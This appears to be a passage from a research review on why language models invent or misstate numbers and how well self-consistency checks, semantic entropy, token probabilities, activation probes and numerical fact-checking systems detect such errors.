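The safeguard reduced errors in every model and raised every score under the stated penalty, but a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. This supports the claim that the choice of score can decide whether a developer adopts a safeguard, though the experiment involved no retraining.

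The models abstained more often as the stated stakes rose, but not often enough. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by abstaining on every question.

GPT-5-mini guessed far more often when it was told how its answers would be scored. With no stated rule, it left 63 percent of the questions unanswered and got 16 percent right. When told that only correct answers would count, it left 1.5 percent unanswered and got 22 percent right, slightly more than the older o4-mini. Most of the guesses it had been withholding would have been wrong.

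Models responded less to stated rules in other tests. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026), models kept answering as the penalty rose, and their average scores fell well below zero, especially on harder questions. Adding a sentence that told them to use their own confidence to decide whether to abstain made almost no difference. According to the paper, simple changes to the prompt can't easily override the tendency to keep answering.

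That conclusion may be too strong, because the prompt's wording mattered a great deal in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), in which models were told to abstain when their confidence fell below a given threshold. Given the same prompt as GPT-4o, Google's Gemma 3 27B abstained on fewer than 5 percent of questions until the threshold reached 80 percent. The researchers had to generate 20 paraphrases of the prompt to find one that produced robust abstention.

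Two scoring rules can also be equivalent in theory but affect models differently. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) describes a study by Zong and colleagues (2026) in which models responded far more to a reward for abstaining than to a penalty for errors. Kalai and colleagues found similar performance under both rules, but their comparison was small.

Training with penalties gives the most direct evidence on whether incentives shape guessing, and the results are mixed. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* reports that reinforcement learning with the threshold in the prompt left one group's models insensitive to it. Mohamadi and colleagues (2025) found that a single model trained to adapt to different penalties responded only weakly, while models trained separately for each penalty did better at high penalties than a cutoff applied from outside. Models can evidently learn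 to hold back under one fixed penalty for errors, but adjusting to whatever penalty the question states seems to be harder.

### Familiar names and early commitment

*Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) looks for the mechanism inside models that decides between answering and abstaining. It uses *sparse autoencoders*, which break a model's activations down into simpler patterns, and finds that some of these patterns indicate whether the model recognizes a name as one it can recall facts about. These patterns also influence the answer. By artificially strengthening them, the researchers could make the model refuse questions about people or things it knew, or invent details about unknown ones that it would otherwise have declined to discuss.

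The patterns appeared in a base model, but they also controlled refusals in the chat version. This suggests that post-training repurposed an existing familiarity signal.

Familiarity with a name is a poor test of whether a model knows a number, because a model can recognize a country without having learned its maternal mortality rate. If the mechanism responds mainly to the name, it would let the model answer whether or not it has learned the rate. This would fit the confident figures for poorer countries in WorldBench, although the study of the mechanism concerned facts about named things in general and did not set out to explain wrong statistics.

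In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied the choice between answering and abstaining in ten open models. Just before a model writes its first word, every possible token has a score. They took the highest score among tokens that begin an answer and subtracted the highest score among tokens that begin an abstention, such as "Unsure". The sign of this difference matched whether the model answered or abstained in 97.6 percent of cases.

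The difference was usually lower for unanswerable questions, so the models contained some information about which questions they couldn't answer. But it still favored answering for an average of 27 percent of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11 percent in one Qwen model to 41 percent in one Gemma model.

Nguyen and colleagues traced a model's decision to answer or abstain to a small group of its components, typically about 5 percent. Components that push towards answering act in earlier layers, and those that push towards abstaining act later, often too weakly to reverse the decision to answer. Amplifying the answering components tenfold almost eliminated wrongful abstentions, but amplifying the abstaining components even a thousandfold had little effect on wrongful answers.

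The questions in these experiments either had no definite answer or came with a text that lacked the answer. An unfamiliar statistic differs because the figure may well exist even though the model never learned it. The models were also small, with 3 to 14 billion parameters in the main experiments, and the questions were not specifically about numbers. Whether the same circuit acts when a large model invents a growth rate is unknown.

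## Can a model's own signals reveal an invented number?

When Adam Kalai and his colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for his birthday three times, it gave three different dates. Even someone who didn't know his birthday could tell that at least two were wrong. Several detection methods use this kind of evidence from the model itself: its answers to a repeated question, its stated confidence, its token probabilities, or its internal activations. Because these methods need no outside source, they also work on figures that nobody has published.

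### Asking the same question again

Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, turned repeated questioning into an algorithm:

1. The model answers the prompt once at temperature zero. This is the answer to check.
2. It answers the same prompt 20 more times at a temperature of 1, so that the wording and the facts can vary.
3. For each sentence of the first answer, a second language model decides whether each of the 20 other answers supports it. "Yes" scores 0, "no" scores 1 and any other reply scores 0.5.
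4. The average of the 20 scores is the sentence's score. The closer it is to 1, the more likely the sentence is false.

The test of SelfCheckGPT used 238 encyclopedia-style passages written by GPT-3, mostly about people, and annotators judged all 1,908 sentences. Scores were the area under the curve of precision against detection rate, which is roughly the average precision over all possible cutoffs. SelfCheckGPT scored 93.4 out of 100 at finding sentences with errors, but random flagging would have scored 73.0 because 73 percent of the sentences contained an error. On the harder task of finding badly wrong sentences in passages that were not complete inventions, it scored 53.2, compared with 29.7 for random flagging.

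Because the passages averaged eight sentences, checking one against 20 extra passages takes about 160 judgments. Using four extra passages ranked the originals by accuracy almost as well as using 20. A small model trained to detect contradictions was nearly as good a judge, scoring 92.5. The version that needs the least compute uses no judge. It counts how often each token appears across the passages and scores a sentence by its rarest token, which gave 85.6. This would pick out a figure that appears in only one passage, but it would also treat "2.8 billion" and "2,800 million" as unrelated.

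A sentence can contain one true figure and one false one, as might have happened with net sales and operating margin in Bing's summary of Gap's results. *FactSelfCheck* (2025) therefore checks each fact separately, written as a triple such as (Gap, net sales, $4.04 billion).

Repeated sampling is less useful when the model has to calculate. Muhammed, Tuccari and colleagues (2026), in *SelfCheck-Eval*, collected five GPT-4o answers to each of 998 problems from a US mathematics competition and checked one answer per problem. The methods they compared could find wrong solutions but had trouble confirming right ones, and further training of the checkers did not solve this.

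An earlier version of the work, Muhammed, Rabby and Auer's *SelfCheckAgent* (2025), reports separate scores for finding wrong and right solutions. With GPT-4o as the judge, the method scored 94.9 at finding wrong solutions, but 86 percent of the solutions contained errors. It scored 30.6 at finding right solutions, where random selection would have scored about 14, and 75.0 at finding accurate sentences in the GPT-3 passages. The score for right solutions may be lower because when a model usually fails, a correct answer disagrees with most of the model's other answers, and the method counts that disagreement against it. The choice of judge also mattered, since the method scored 57.6 at finding right solutions with the older GPT-3.5.

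### Are 5.02 and 5.38 the same answer?

Comparing answers requires a decision about which ones agree. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* makes that decision explicit. The method samples ten answers to a question and sorts them into clusters with the same meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question, which a language model judges. The spread over the clusters is the *semantic entropy*:

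H = −Σ P(c) ln P(c)

The sum runs over all clusters, and P(c) is the probability of cluster c. If token probabilities are available, P(c) is the sum of the probabilities of the answers in the cluster. Otherwise, it is the cluster's share of the ten answers, which worked about as well. If all ten answers mean the same thing, P(c) is 1 and the entropy is 0.

The main experiment used six open models and five sets of questions on trivia, biology, arithmetic and general knowledge. It measured the *AUC*, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Semantic entropy averaged 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy calculated from the exact wording, which treats "Paris" and "It's Paris" as different answers.

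The method can wrongly flag a number as unreliable when the model gives it at different levels of precision. In one example from the paper, a model was asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, and it sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The clustering separated these answers, so the method wrongly predicted that the model's answer was unreliable. The model's main answer, 1 October 1998, agreed with the reference answer, which gave only the year.

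Decimals create the same problem. Suppose a model gives these ten answers for a country's growth rate, in percent:

5.02, 5.07, 5.11, 5.14, 5.18, 5.21, 5.24, 5.29, 5.33, 5.38

If they all count as "about 5 percent", there is one cluster and the entropy is 0. If each counts as a different answer, there are ten clusters with a probability of 0.1 each:

H = −10 × (0.1 × ln 0.1) = ln 10 ≈ 2.30

This is the highest value that ten answers can produce, so changing only the tolerance moves the result from complete agreement to complete disagreement.

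| Answers count as the same if they | Clusters | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| round to the same whole number | 1 | 0 |
| round to the same tenth | 5 | 1.50 |
| are identical | 10 | 2.30 |

Even with a fixed tolerance, the entropy depends on how the answers are clustered. Suppose two answers match if they differ by no more than 0.05. Each answer in the list then matches the next, although the first and last differ by 0.36. The published algorithm compares a new answer with only the first member of each cluster. It would form five pairs if it processed this list from left to right, giving an entropy of ln 5, or 1.61. A later version of the method, which joins all answers connected by a chain of matches, would put all ten into one cluster, giving an entropy of 0.

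Entropy also ignores how far apart the answers are. If only identical answers counted as the same, ten different answers scattered between 1 and 40 percent would also have an entropy of 2.30. For a question with a numerical answer, the standard deviation is more informative. It is 0.11 percentage points for the list above, compared with about 0.8 for Claude's repeated answers about US growth in the Federal Reserve study. A user would still have to decide how much variation is too much, but could set that limit in percentage points.

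A sample of ten answers can also understate a model's uncertainty. If the model chose evenly among 1,000 values, the entropy would be ln 1,000, or 6.9, but the entropy measured from ten answers can't exceed ln 10, or 2.3. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) addresses this by estimating how many different meanings the model could produce, including those missing from the sample.

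*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) describes several other successors, which change different steps. SRE-UQ adjusts the token probabilities before sampling. Self-Assessment turns the clusters into multiple-choice options and reads the probability the model gives to each. These changes may improve the estimate, but someone still has to decide whether 5.02 and 5.38 are the same answer.

The method requires ten times as much text as a single answer, plus the comparisons. Ten answers form 45 pairs, so checking every pair in both directions takes 90 judgments. *Comparing Uncertainty Measurement and Mitigation Methods for Large Language Models* (2025) found that the judge often failed to recognize when two short answers meant the same thing, which split the clusters and inflated the entropy. Most questions about statistics have short answers, so this error could affect them.

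Longer texts need an extra step, because a model regenerating a sentence may write about someone's family one time and their career the next. To apply semantic entropy to biographies written by GPT-4, researchers extracted the claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and sampled three new answers to every question.

### Stated confidence

Asking the model how sure it is would take much less computation. One established method, *P(True)*, shows the model several of its own answers, asks whether its main answer is true or false, and reads the probability of "true" from the model's output. In the semantic entropy experiments, this had an AUC of 0.698, even though the prompt included examples with known answers. P(True) improved with model size, so larger models may do better.

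In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) asked two Llama models whether their own sentences contained a hallucination. The models' judgments had an AUC of 0.81 to 0.89 for short trivia answers but only 0.58 to 0.68 for sentences from long answers. Training the models for this task barely helped.

These results show how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, which is different from calibration. A model that states 99 percent confidence in every right answer and 98 percent in every wrong one separates them perfectly but is badly calibrated. *Comparing Uncertainty Measurement and Mitigation Methods for Large Language Models* found that no kind of method was best at both.

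The February 2026 experiment by Kalai and colleagues gives indirect evidence about the calibration of newer models. All four models scored below zero when a wrong answer lost nine points, so each was right on fewer than 90 percent of the questions it answered, even though it could abstain. The models may have been overconfident, or they may have failed to account for the penalty.

### Probabilities of numbers in pieces

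Token probabilities cost almost nothing, because the model calculates them anyway. Manakul and colleagues tested two ways of combining them into a score for a sentence:

average score = −(1/J) × Σ ln pⱼ

maximum score = the largest value of −ln pⱼ

Here pⱼ is the probability of the jth token and J is the number of tokens. On the GPT-3 passages, the average scored 83.2 at finding sentences with errors, and the maximum, which depends only on the least likely token, scored 87.5. Both are well above the 73.0 for random flagging but below SelfCheckGPT's 93.4.

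A number that takes several tokens has no single probability to read, and the two formulas can both mislead. Imagine a model that writes one digit at a time and is undecided between the years 1998 and 2001. It gives the first digit, "1", a probability of 0.5. Once that digit is on the page, the rest of 1998 follows almost automatically, with a probability of, say, 0.99 per digit. The probability of the whole year is

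0.5 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 ≈ 0.49

but the average score corresponds to 0.83 per token. Most of the digits look certain because they only complete a choice that the model has already made.

The maximum score would catch the uncertain first digit, but it doesn't distinguish a large uncertainty in the number's value from a small one. Suppose a model writes the population 48213 with a probability of 0.99 for each of the first four digits and 0.1 for the last. It has narrowed the figure down to a range of ten people. If the first digit has a probability of 0.1 and the others 0.99, the figure could be wrong by tens of thousands. Both cases have the same average score, maximum score and total probability (about 0.1).

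A model may assign a high probability to a growth rate overall but divide it among "5.2", "5.20" and "just over 5", so each has a low probability. Scores are also hard to compare between models that split numbers into tokens differently.

Some companies don't give users the token probabilities. Manakul and colleagues ran GPT-3's text through an open LLaMA model and used LLaMA's probabilities instead. The average score fell to 75.4, barely better than random. Entropy, which uses the probabilities of all possible tokens, did better at 80.8. However, LLaMA's probabilities also reflect how unusual GPT-3's wording is for LLaMA.

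### Probes on internal activations

A *probe* predicts whether a statement is false from the activations inside the model. Obeso and colleagues used a *linear* probe, which calculates a weighted sum of the activations at each token and converts it into a probability:

p = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of activations, w and b are learned weights, and σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The probe runs while the model writes, so it can flag a figure as soon as it appears.

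To train it, they needed text with the false parts marked. Llama and other open models answered thousands of questions at length, with instructions to include specific details such as numbers and dates. Claude Sonnet 4 then searched the web and marked names, dates, citations and other details as supported, not supported or impossible to verify. Details in the last two groups counted as hallucinated. The training data also included some short trivia answers.

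The labels include figures. The instructions to Claude list "specific quantities/statistics", and a published sample of the marked passages contains "43.5 meters", "0.5 mg/L" and "15 patients". But the instructions also tell Claude to look for clear fabrications and ignore small technicalities. An invented growth rate of 9 percent would probably count as false, while a rate that blends a first estimate with a revision might pass as supported. Claude also mislabels some details. In a test with 904 planted errors, it caught 81 percent and wrongly marked 16 percent of the unchanged details.

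Splitting numbers into tokens affects probes as well. In "born in 2002", the error may lie only in the final "02". The probe is therefore trained to give a high score to at least one token of a false detail, and the highest token score becomes the score for the whole detail.

The table shows the AUC for Llama-3.3-70B. The last row is for a probe with *adapters*, small trainable additions to the model's own layers.

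| Method | Long factual answers | Medical answers | Trivia | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Linear probe | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| Probe with adapters | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.88 |

The comparison may be somewhat unfair to semantic entropy in long answers. Obeso and colleagues cut the text off just before each detail and had the model continue it ten times. The continuations can differ because the model changes the subject, a problem the original method avoids by writing questions.

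In a test on Llama-3.1-8B that used standard language software to sort details by type, probe accuracy was broadly similar for all types with at least 200 examples. Dates were among the most common types, while percentages and other numbers appeared less often. This is encouraging for figures, but the test does not show whether the probe detects small numerical errors.

At a 10 percent false alarm rate, the probe with adapters caught 72 percent of the hallucinated details in Llama-3.3-70B's long factual answers. If a text contained 1,000 figures and 40 of them were false, the probe would catch about 29 of the false ones and wrongly flag 96 true ones, so its precision would be 23 percent.

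Obeso and colleagues also used a probe to stop the model mid-answer and make it abstain. On SimpleQA, this raised the accuracy of Llama-3.3-70B's attempted answers from 28 to 50 percent, but the share of questions it attempted fell from 76 to 19 percent. Wrong answers fell from about 55 to 9 percent of all questions, and right answers from about 21 to 10 percent. The researchers consider the loss too large for ordinary use.

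### New topics and other models

Training a probe takes a lot of work because each label requires a search, so a probe that worked for many subjects and models would be more practical. Obeso and colleagues took the medical questions and mathematics problems in the table from collections they hadn't used in training, and the probes did well on both. The training questions covered medicine, so the mathematics problems are the better test of transfer to a new kind of task. But in the semantic entropy study, a simple classifier trained on a model's final activations became less accurate when the questions came from a different collection.

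The training material may explain the difference. Obeso and colleagues trained on long answers about many subjects, while the earlier classifier was trained on one question collection at a time. Their results support this explanation. On long answers, probes trained only on short trivia answers had an AUC about 0.10 lower than probes trained on long ones. On short answers, probes trained on long answers had an AUC less than 0.05 lower than probes trained on short ones.

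Probes also worked on text from other models, with an AUC usually only 0.02 to 0.04 lower. Someone could therefore check a chatbot's answer by running it through an open model with a probe, without access to the chatbot's own activations. Probes on larger models did better, and every probe did worse on text from larger models. Obeso and colleagues suggest that a large model may state correct facts that a smaller one never learned, so a probe on the smaller model can't distinguish them from inventions. This would be a serious problem when checking obscure statistics.

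Reading activations adds almost no computation at run time, but adapters can change the model. Without a safeguard, they reduced Llama-3.1-8B's score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, from 71 to 63 percent. Penalizing changes to the model's output restored the score and kept nearly all the improvement in detection. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) proposes small neural networks in place of linear probes and reports better detection.

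### Wrong the same way every time

If a model answers 2.3 percent ten times, its semantic entropy is zero whether the true figure is 2.3 or 4.1. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* states that semantic entropy targets arbitrary errors and does not help with errors that a model learned from false training text. SelfCheckGPT and the two-answer safeguard that Kalai and colleagues tested have the same weakness. Token probabilities don't reveal these learned errors either, because frequent repetition in the training text makes a false figure as likely a continuation as a true one.

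A model can also give consistently wrong numbers that aren't common misconceptions. In the Federal Reserve study, for example, Claude's inflation estimates varied little but were biased, so drawing more samples would only measure the wrong value more precisely.

A model can get a question wrong every time and still give different wrong answers. For their trivia test, Obeso and colleagues asked each question five times and kept only those that the model always got right or always got wrong. Semantic entropy still had an AUC of 0.81 for the larger Llama model and 0.91 for the smaller one, so many of the wrong answers must have varied. However, leaving out the questions with mixed results probably made the test easier for every method.

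A probe could in principle catch consistent errors, because its training labels come from outside the model. It can learn any difference between the activations for true and false statements, even if the model's answers never vary. But there may be no difference if the model learned a false figure the same way it learned true ones. The published results don't separate these learned errors from inventions, so they don't show how often probes catch the learned ones.

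### Not knowing, and erring despite knowing

A model can give a wrong figure even when it has learned the right one, as GPT-4o's uneven recall of Apple's share price showed. Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) tried to distinguish such errors from ignorance in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*.

Researchers asked three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters general knowledge questions, six times each. They classed a model as not knowing an answer if it was wrong all six times, and as knowing it if it was right all six times. They then asked the known questions again with different prompts. Some prompts contained typos or examples with false answers, while others only told the model to be factual and precise. The models gave wrong answers to between 4 and 24 percent of the questions they had known. Even the instruction to be factual caused errors on 4 to 12 percent.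 With that instruction, Llama-3.1-8B changed its answer for Greenland's national animal from the polar bear to the Arctic fox.

Errors on known and unknown questions need different remedies. Adding a sentence that asked for factual answers regardless of problems in the text corrected between 9 and 51 percent of the errors on known questions, depending on the model and prompt, but no more than about 3 percent of the errors on unknown ones. A model that never learned a country's maternal mortality rate must use a source or abstain.

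Repeated sampling works best when the model doesn't know the answer and its guesses vary. It will miss the error if the model makes the same guess each time, such as a round number. It can also miss an error when the model does know the answer but the prompt keeps producing the same wrong one. Rewording the question may then reveal the error. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* describes SAC3, a method that samples answers to paraphrased questions and from different models. A second model could expose an error that the first keeps repeating, unless both learned it from the same text.

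Low stated confidence or token probabilities may be a sign of ignorance, but they don't show whether the model lacks the figure or failed to retrieve it. The model's activations contain more information. Simhi and colleagues trained linear classifiers on them to distinguish between correct answers, errors caused by ignorance, and errors made despite knowing the answer, and all the classifiers did clearly better than chance. They also found that models differed in which questions they got wrong despite knowing the answer, and that a classifier for these errors worked better when trained on examples from the model it was meant to check.

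The experiment left out questions that a model answered correctly only some of the time. Many statistics may belong in this group, such as a growth rate that the model has learned roughly but not exactly.

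## How well does software check numbers against outside sources?

When a model has learned a false figure, its own signals often fail to reveal the error, but an outside source can. Most automatic checkers use a shortened version of the manual procedure: they restate the claim, search for evidence, read it and give a verdict.

### From one sentence to a verdict

In *QuanTemp* (2024), V, Anand and colleagues collected 15,514 claims with numbers or dates that professional fact-checkers had already rated. (The first author's surname is the single letter V.) One of them reads: "Under GOP plan, U.S. families making $86k see avg tax increase of $794." The fact-checkers rated it false. The team's software processed it in four steps:

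1. *Claim extraction.* The sentence makes more than one assertion, so a language model turned it into three questions. One asked whether people making about $86,000 would pay roughly $794 more.
2. *Search.* For each question, a keyword search fetched 100 short passages from a collection of web pages. A small language model ranked them by similarity in meaning and kept the best one, which left three passages for the claim.
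3. *Reading the evidence.* A classifier received the claim, the questions and the passages. It had learned from thousands of rated claims to judge whether a passage supports or contradicts a statement.
4. *Verdict.* The classifier chose between "True", "False" and "Conflicting", which means partly true. It chose "False".

Both figures in the claim are genuine. According to the evidence printed in the paper, 8 million households earning up to $86,100 would pay an average of $794 more. But these are only 6.5 percent of the nearly 122 million households in the lower three fifths of incomes, and the claim is about families at that income in general. A program that only searched for the two amounts would find both and approve the sentence. The verdict also depended on the search questions, and it was "Conflicting" when the software searched with the claim's own wording.

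Checking a text statement by statement became common with *FActScore* (2023), in which Min, Krishna and colleagues split model-written biographies into short statements and calculated the share that Wikipedia supported. In *Long-form factuality in large language models* (2024), Wei, Yang and colleagues introduced SAFE, a checker that uses Google instead of Wikipedia. A language model writes search queries for each statement and reasons about the results. SAFE agreed with human raters on 72 percent of about 16,000 statements. The researchers reviewed 100 of the disagreements and found SAFE right in 76 and the raters right in 19. If that sample is typical, SAFE was wrong and the raters were right on about 5 percent of all statements (19 percent of 28 percent), and both were wrong on some others. These tests covered facts of every kind, and numbers have turned out to be harder to check.

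### Scores on numerical claims

Fact-checkers mostly pick claims that look doubtful, so 58 percent of the QuanTemp claims are false, 23 percent conflicting and only 19 percent true. Accuracy would flatter a program that called everything false. Researchers therefore use the *F1 score*, which combines precision and detection rate:

F1 = 2 × precision × detection rate / (precision + detection rate)

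Researchers calculate F1 separately for each label, so the score for "True" measures how well a program identifies true claims. The *macro-F1* is the plain average of these scores, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. On the QuanTemp test set, a program that called every claim false would be right 57 percent of the time. Its F1 would be 0.73 for "False" and 0 for the other two labels, giving a macro-F1 of 0.24.

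The best system that V and colleagues tested scored 0.583. To measure how much the search matters, they gave one kind of classifier different evidence. It scored 0.525 with passages found using the claim's own wording and 0.571 with passages found using the questions. It scored only 0.629 with the explanations that the fact-checkers had written, so even an ideal search would have left most of its errors uncorrected. Some of these errors may come from the labels, because the dataset reduces the rating scales of 45 organizations to three categories, and the border between "False" and "Conflicting" probably varies among them.

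CheckThat!, an annual competition for fact-checking software, used these claims in 2025 and added new ones in English, Spanish and Arabic. A team from the LIS computer science laboratory in Marseille won in all three languages. *LIS at CheckThat! 2025* (Le, Badache and colleagues, 2025) describes the team's system, which is built from open models. One model writes three questions about the claim, a second finds the best passage for each question, and a third, trained on the rated claims, gives the verdict. The table shows the system's test results and the scores a program would get by calling every claim false, which were calculated from the number of claims in each category.

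| | English | Spanish | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 for true claims | 0.633 | 0.309 | 0.955 |
| F1 for false claims | 0.828 | 0.931 | 0.968 |
| F1 for conflicting claims | 0.325 | 0.271 | label not used |
| Macro-F1 | 0.595 | 0.503 | 0.962 |
| F1 for false claims if every claim is called false | 0.767 | 0.920 | 0.728 |
| Macro-F1 if every claim is called false | 0.256 | 0.307 | 0.364 |

The Arabic test was easier because it had no "Conflicting" label, the one on which the system did worst. But this explains only part of the gap, since the other two F1 scores average 0.73 in English and 0.62 in Spanish, still far below the 0.96 in Arabic. In Spanish, the system had only 127 true claims to learn from, and 85 percent of the test claims were false. Its F1 for false claims was 0.931, only slightly above the 0.920 it would have scored by calling every claim false.

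The second-best Arabic system scored only 0.635, so having two labels did not make the task easy for everyone. The organizers call the winning score surprisingly high (V, Setty and colleagues, 2025, *Overview of the CLEF-2025 CheckThat! Lab Task 3 on Fact-Checking Numerical Claims*). They credit better search and the team's decision to train its model for the task instead of only prompting it. Another possible explanation is that the model learned to tell true claims from false ones by style. The Arabic claims came from news outlets, social media and fact-checking websites, and the true ones may have come mostly from one kind of source and the false ones from another. Running the system without any evidence would test this.

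The paper on the winning system also mislabels a figure, giving the English score of 59.54 percent as the Spanish score in one passage. Someone who checked that passage by searching for "59.54" would find the number again in the paper's discussion of the English results and might think the Spanish score was confirmed.

The low scores for "Conflicting" may partly be due to the prompt. The model is instructed to answer "False" if the evidence is "too weak or insufficient" and "Conflicting" if it is incomplete or inconclusive. Those conditions overlap, and neither matches the dataset, where "Conflicting" means that a claim is partly right. A checker for chatbot answers would need a separate verdict for figures on which it found no evidence, since many invented figures will have none.

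Only one of ten English systems, the LIS team's, beat the best result from the original QuanTemp study, and V and colleagues report that its lead was not statistically significant. The last-place system may have called every claim false, since its score of 0.2557 is exactly what that would produce.

The organizers changed the task for 2026. According to *The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab* (2026), participants receive each claim with its evidence and several lines of reasoning written by a language model, each ending in a verdict. Their software must rank these by how useful they are for reaching the right verdict, then give its own verdict. Sinha and Shrestha (2026), in *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026*, report a macro-F1 of 0.590 in English for their best system. This is almost the same as the 2025 winner's score, but the two tasks are too different for a direct comparison. The system's F1 for conflicting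 claims was only 0.127, so its average for the other two labels must have been about 0.82.

According to their description, the ranking model saw only the claim and the verdict at the end of each line of reasoning. If so, it never read the evidence. It could learn which claims sound false, but otherwise it relied on the verdicts the first model had reached from the evidence. This may be enough for a decent score on a test set, but it would easily miss a plausible invented figure.

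Splitting claims into parts lowered this system's macro-F1 to 0.558, although turning claims into questions had helped in the QuanTemp study. The difference may be due to how the two teams used the parts. V and colleagues used the questions to find better evidence. Sinha and Shrestha trained their model on the parts and labeled each one with the whole claim's verdict, so when only half of a claim was wrong, the model would have been trained to call the true half false. Sinha and Shrestha conclude only that splitting added noise.

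*A Benchmark for Open-Domain Numerical Fact-Checking Enhanced by Claim Decomposition* (V, Prabhu and Anand, 2025) supplies relevant evidence for each numerical claim, because earlier collections relied on loosely supervised web searches. This newer dataset may make the search step easier to study.

People made all the claims in these datasets, often in politics or on social media, and many of the claims are misleading for reasons that have little to do with their numbers. An operating margin invented by a chatbot may be easier to check, because one company report can show whether it is right. The scores therefore don't measure how often software makes mistakes when checking chatbot answers.

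### Changing the number to see if the verdict changes

A checker can reach the right verdict without comparing the figures. In *NumPert*, Aarnes and Setty (2025) tested how closely models read figures by altering the numbers in claims from QuanTemp and asking ten models to judge the claims again from the same evidence. In one example, a model answered "True" to an altered claim that a company's revenue was "fifty million dollars", although the evidence put it at 5,000,000 dollars.

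The table shows the percentage of correct answers from three of the models when the prompt contained no examples. All the claims were true before the researchers altered them.

| Claim shown to the model | Right answer | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original claim | True | 76 | 83 | 87 |
| Range that includes the true figure | True | 73 | 44 | 70 |
| Range that excludes the true figure | False | 92 | 93 | 82 |
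| Random figure with as many digits | False | 89 | 97 | 91 |
| Different figure, written in words | False | 86 | 84 | 69 |
| Percentage with a minus sign added | False | 33 | 55 | 63 |
| Figure hidden behind "#" signs | False | 20 | 26 | 11 |

The random replacements most resemble invented numbers, and these models caught about nine in ten of them. The figures written in words are a harder test because they were only 10 percent higher than the true ones, according to the paper's appendix. GPT-5 missed about one in seven of these, and the smaller GPT-4o-mini missed 43 percent. A figure that mixes a first estimate with a later revision could easily be less than 10 percent off.

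High scores on altered claims are useful only if the model also accepts true ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash rejected 93 percent of the wrong ranges but also 56 percent of the correct ones, so it seems to have been prone to rejecting ranges in general. GPT-5 rejected almost a quarter of the unaltered true claims. The next section covers what false alarms at that rate mean for a text in which most figures are right.

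The two lowest rows are less alarming than they look. A claim whose figure is hidden is neither true nor false, but the models had to label it one or the other. They tended to fill in the missing number from the evidence and approve the claim. They often treated the minus sign as a typing error, as a human reader might, and that row covers only 51 claims. Still, a checker that silently corrects a claim before judging it will miss errors that the reader sees.

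Aarnes and Setty also tried a prompt with examples of altered claims and the right verdicts. With this prompt and reasoning mode on, Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 88 percent of the added minus signs, up from 59 percent, but its acceptance of unaltered true claims fell from 72 to 63 percent. The examples seem to have made models stricter about all numbers. When a claim gave 330,000 dollars and the evidence gave 300,000, one model called the discrepancy minor under the plain prompt and significant under the new one. Neither prompt specified how much difference to allow.

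According to the abstract, even leading commercial models lost up to 62 percent in accuracy, but the results include a larger drop. When the prompt contained two ordinary examples, GPT-4o's accuracy fell 73 percentage points, from 87 percent on the original true claims to 14 percent on those with hidden figures. The newest model in the study was GPT-5, from August 2025, so current models may do better.

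### Which source a model believes

NumPert supplied the evidence and took it to be right. A web search may return several different figures, and the model has to decide which source to trust. Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, tested this with 13 models in almost 670,000 trials. The questions all had numerical answers and included trivia, US opinion surveys and World Bank statistics. Each trial had three steps:

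1. The model answered a question from memory.
2. The researchers told it that a named news site gave a certain answer, which was the true value multiplied by ⅓, ½, 1, 2 or 3.
3. They asked what the model thought now and recorded how far its answer had moved.

The 132 news sites varied in popularity and in reliability, which the researchers took from a combination of published ratings. Reliable sites moved the models' answers only slightly further than unreliable ones did, though a sensible reader would give them more weight. In pairs of trials with the same question and the same distortion, the more reliable site moved the answer further 51 or 52 percent of the time, depending on the model, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. Popularity had about twice as much influence as reliability, though both effects were tiny (correlations of 0.07 and 0.03).

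The study also measured whether models moved more when the claim would improve their answer. The possible improvement is

I = |first answer − true value| − |claim − true value|

Suppose the true value is 100, the model first answers 130 and the news site reports 200. The model's error is 30 and the site's is 100. I is the first error minus the second, or −70, so the model should keep its answer. If the site reports 100, I is 30 and the model should change its answer to match. In comparisons of claims with different values of I, GPT-5 changed its answer more for the claim with the higher I 55 percent of the time, the best result of any model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the worst result, at 40 percent.

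A model can't calculate I because it doesn't have the true value. It can only judge which figure is more plausible. GPT-5 was much better at keeping correct answers. When its first answer was right and the claim was wrong, it kept its answer 92 percent of the time. Across all models and trials, the first answer was right in 36.5 percent of cases, and the models abandoned it in 8.2 percent. When the first answer was wrong, they moved away from the true value (22.1 percent of all trials) slightly more often than towards it (21.3 percent).

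Those last two figures depend on the study's design. Four of the five multipliers produce a false claim, and real news sites are presumably wrong less often. This may also explain an apparent conflict with WorldBench, in which search greatly reduced one model's errors about poorer countries, since a model that accepts whatever it reads will do well if the pages are right. Ashkinaze and colleagues found that models used outside claims best on the sets of questions they could already answer well, so a bad page is most dangerous for the obscure statistics that people most need to look up.

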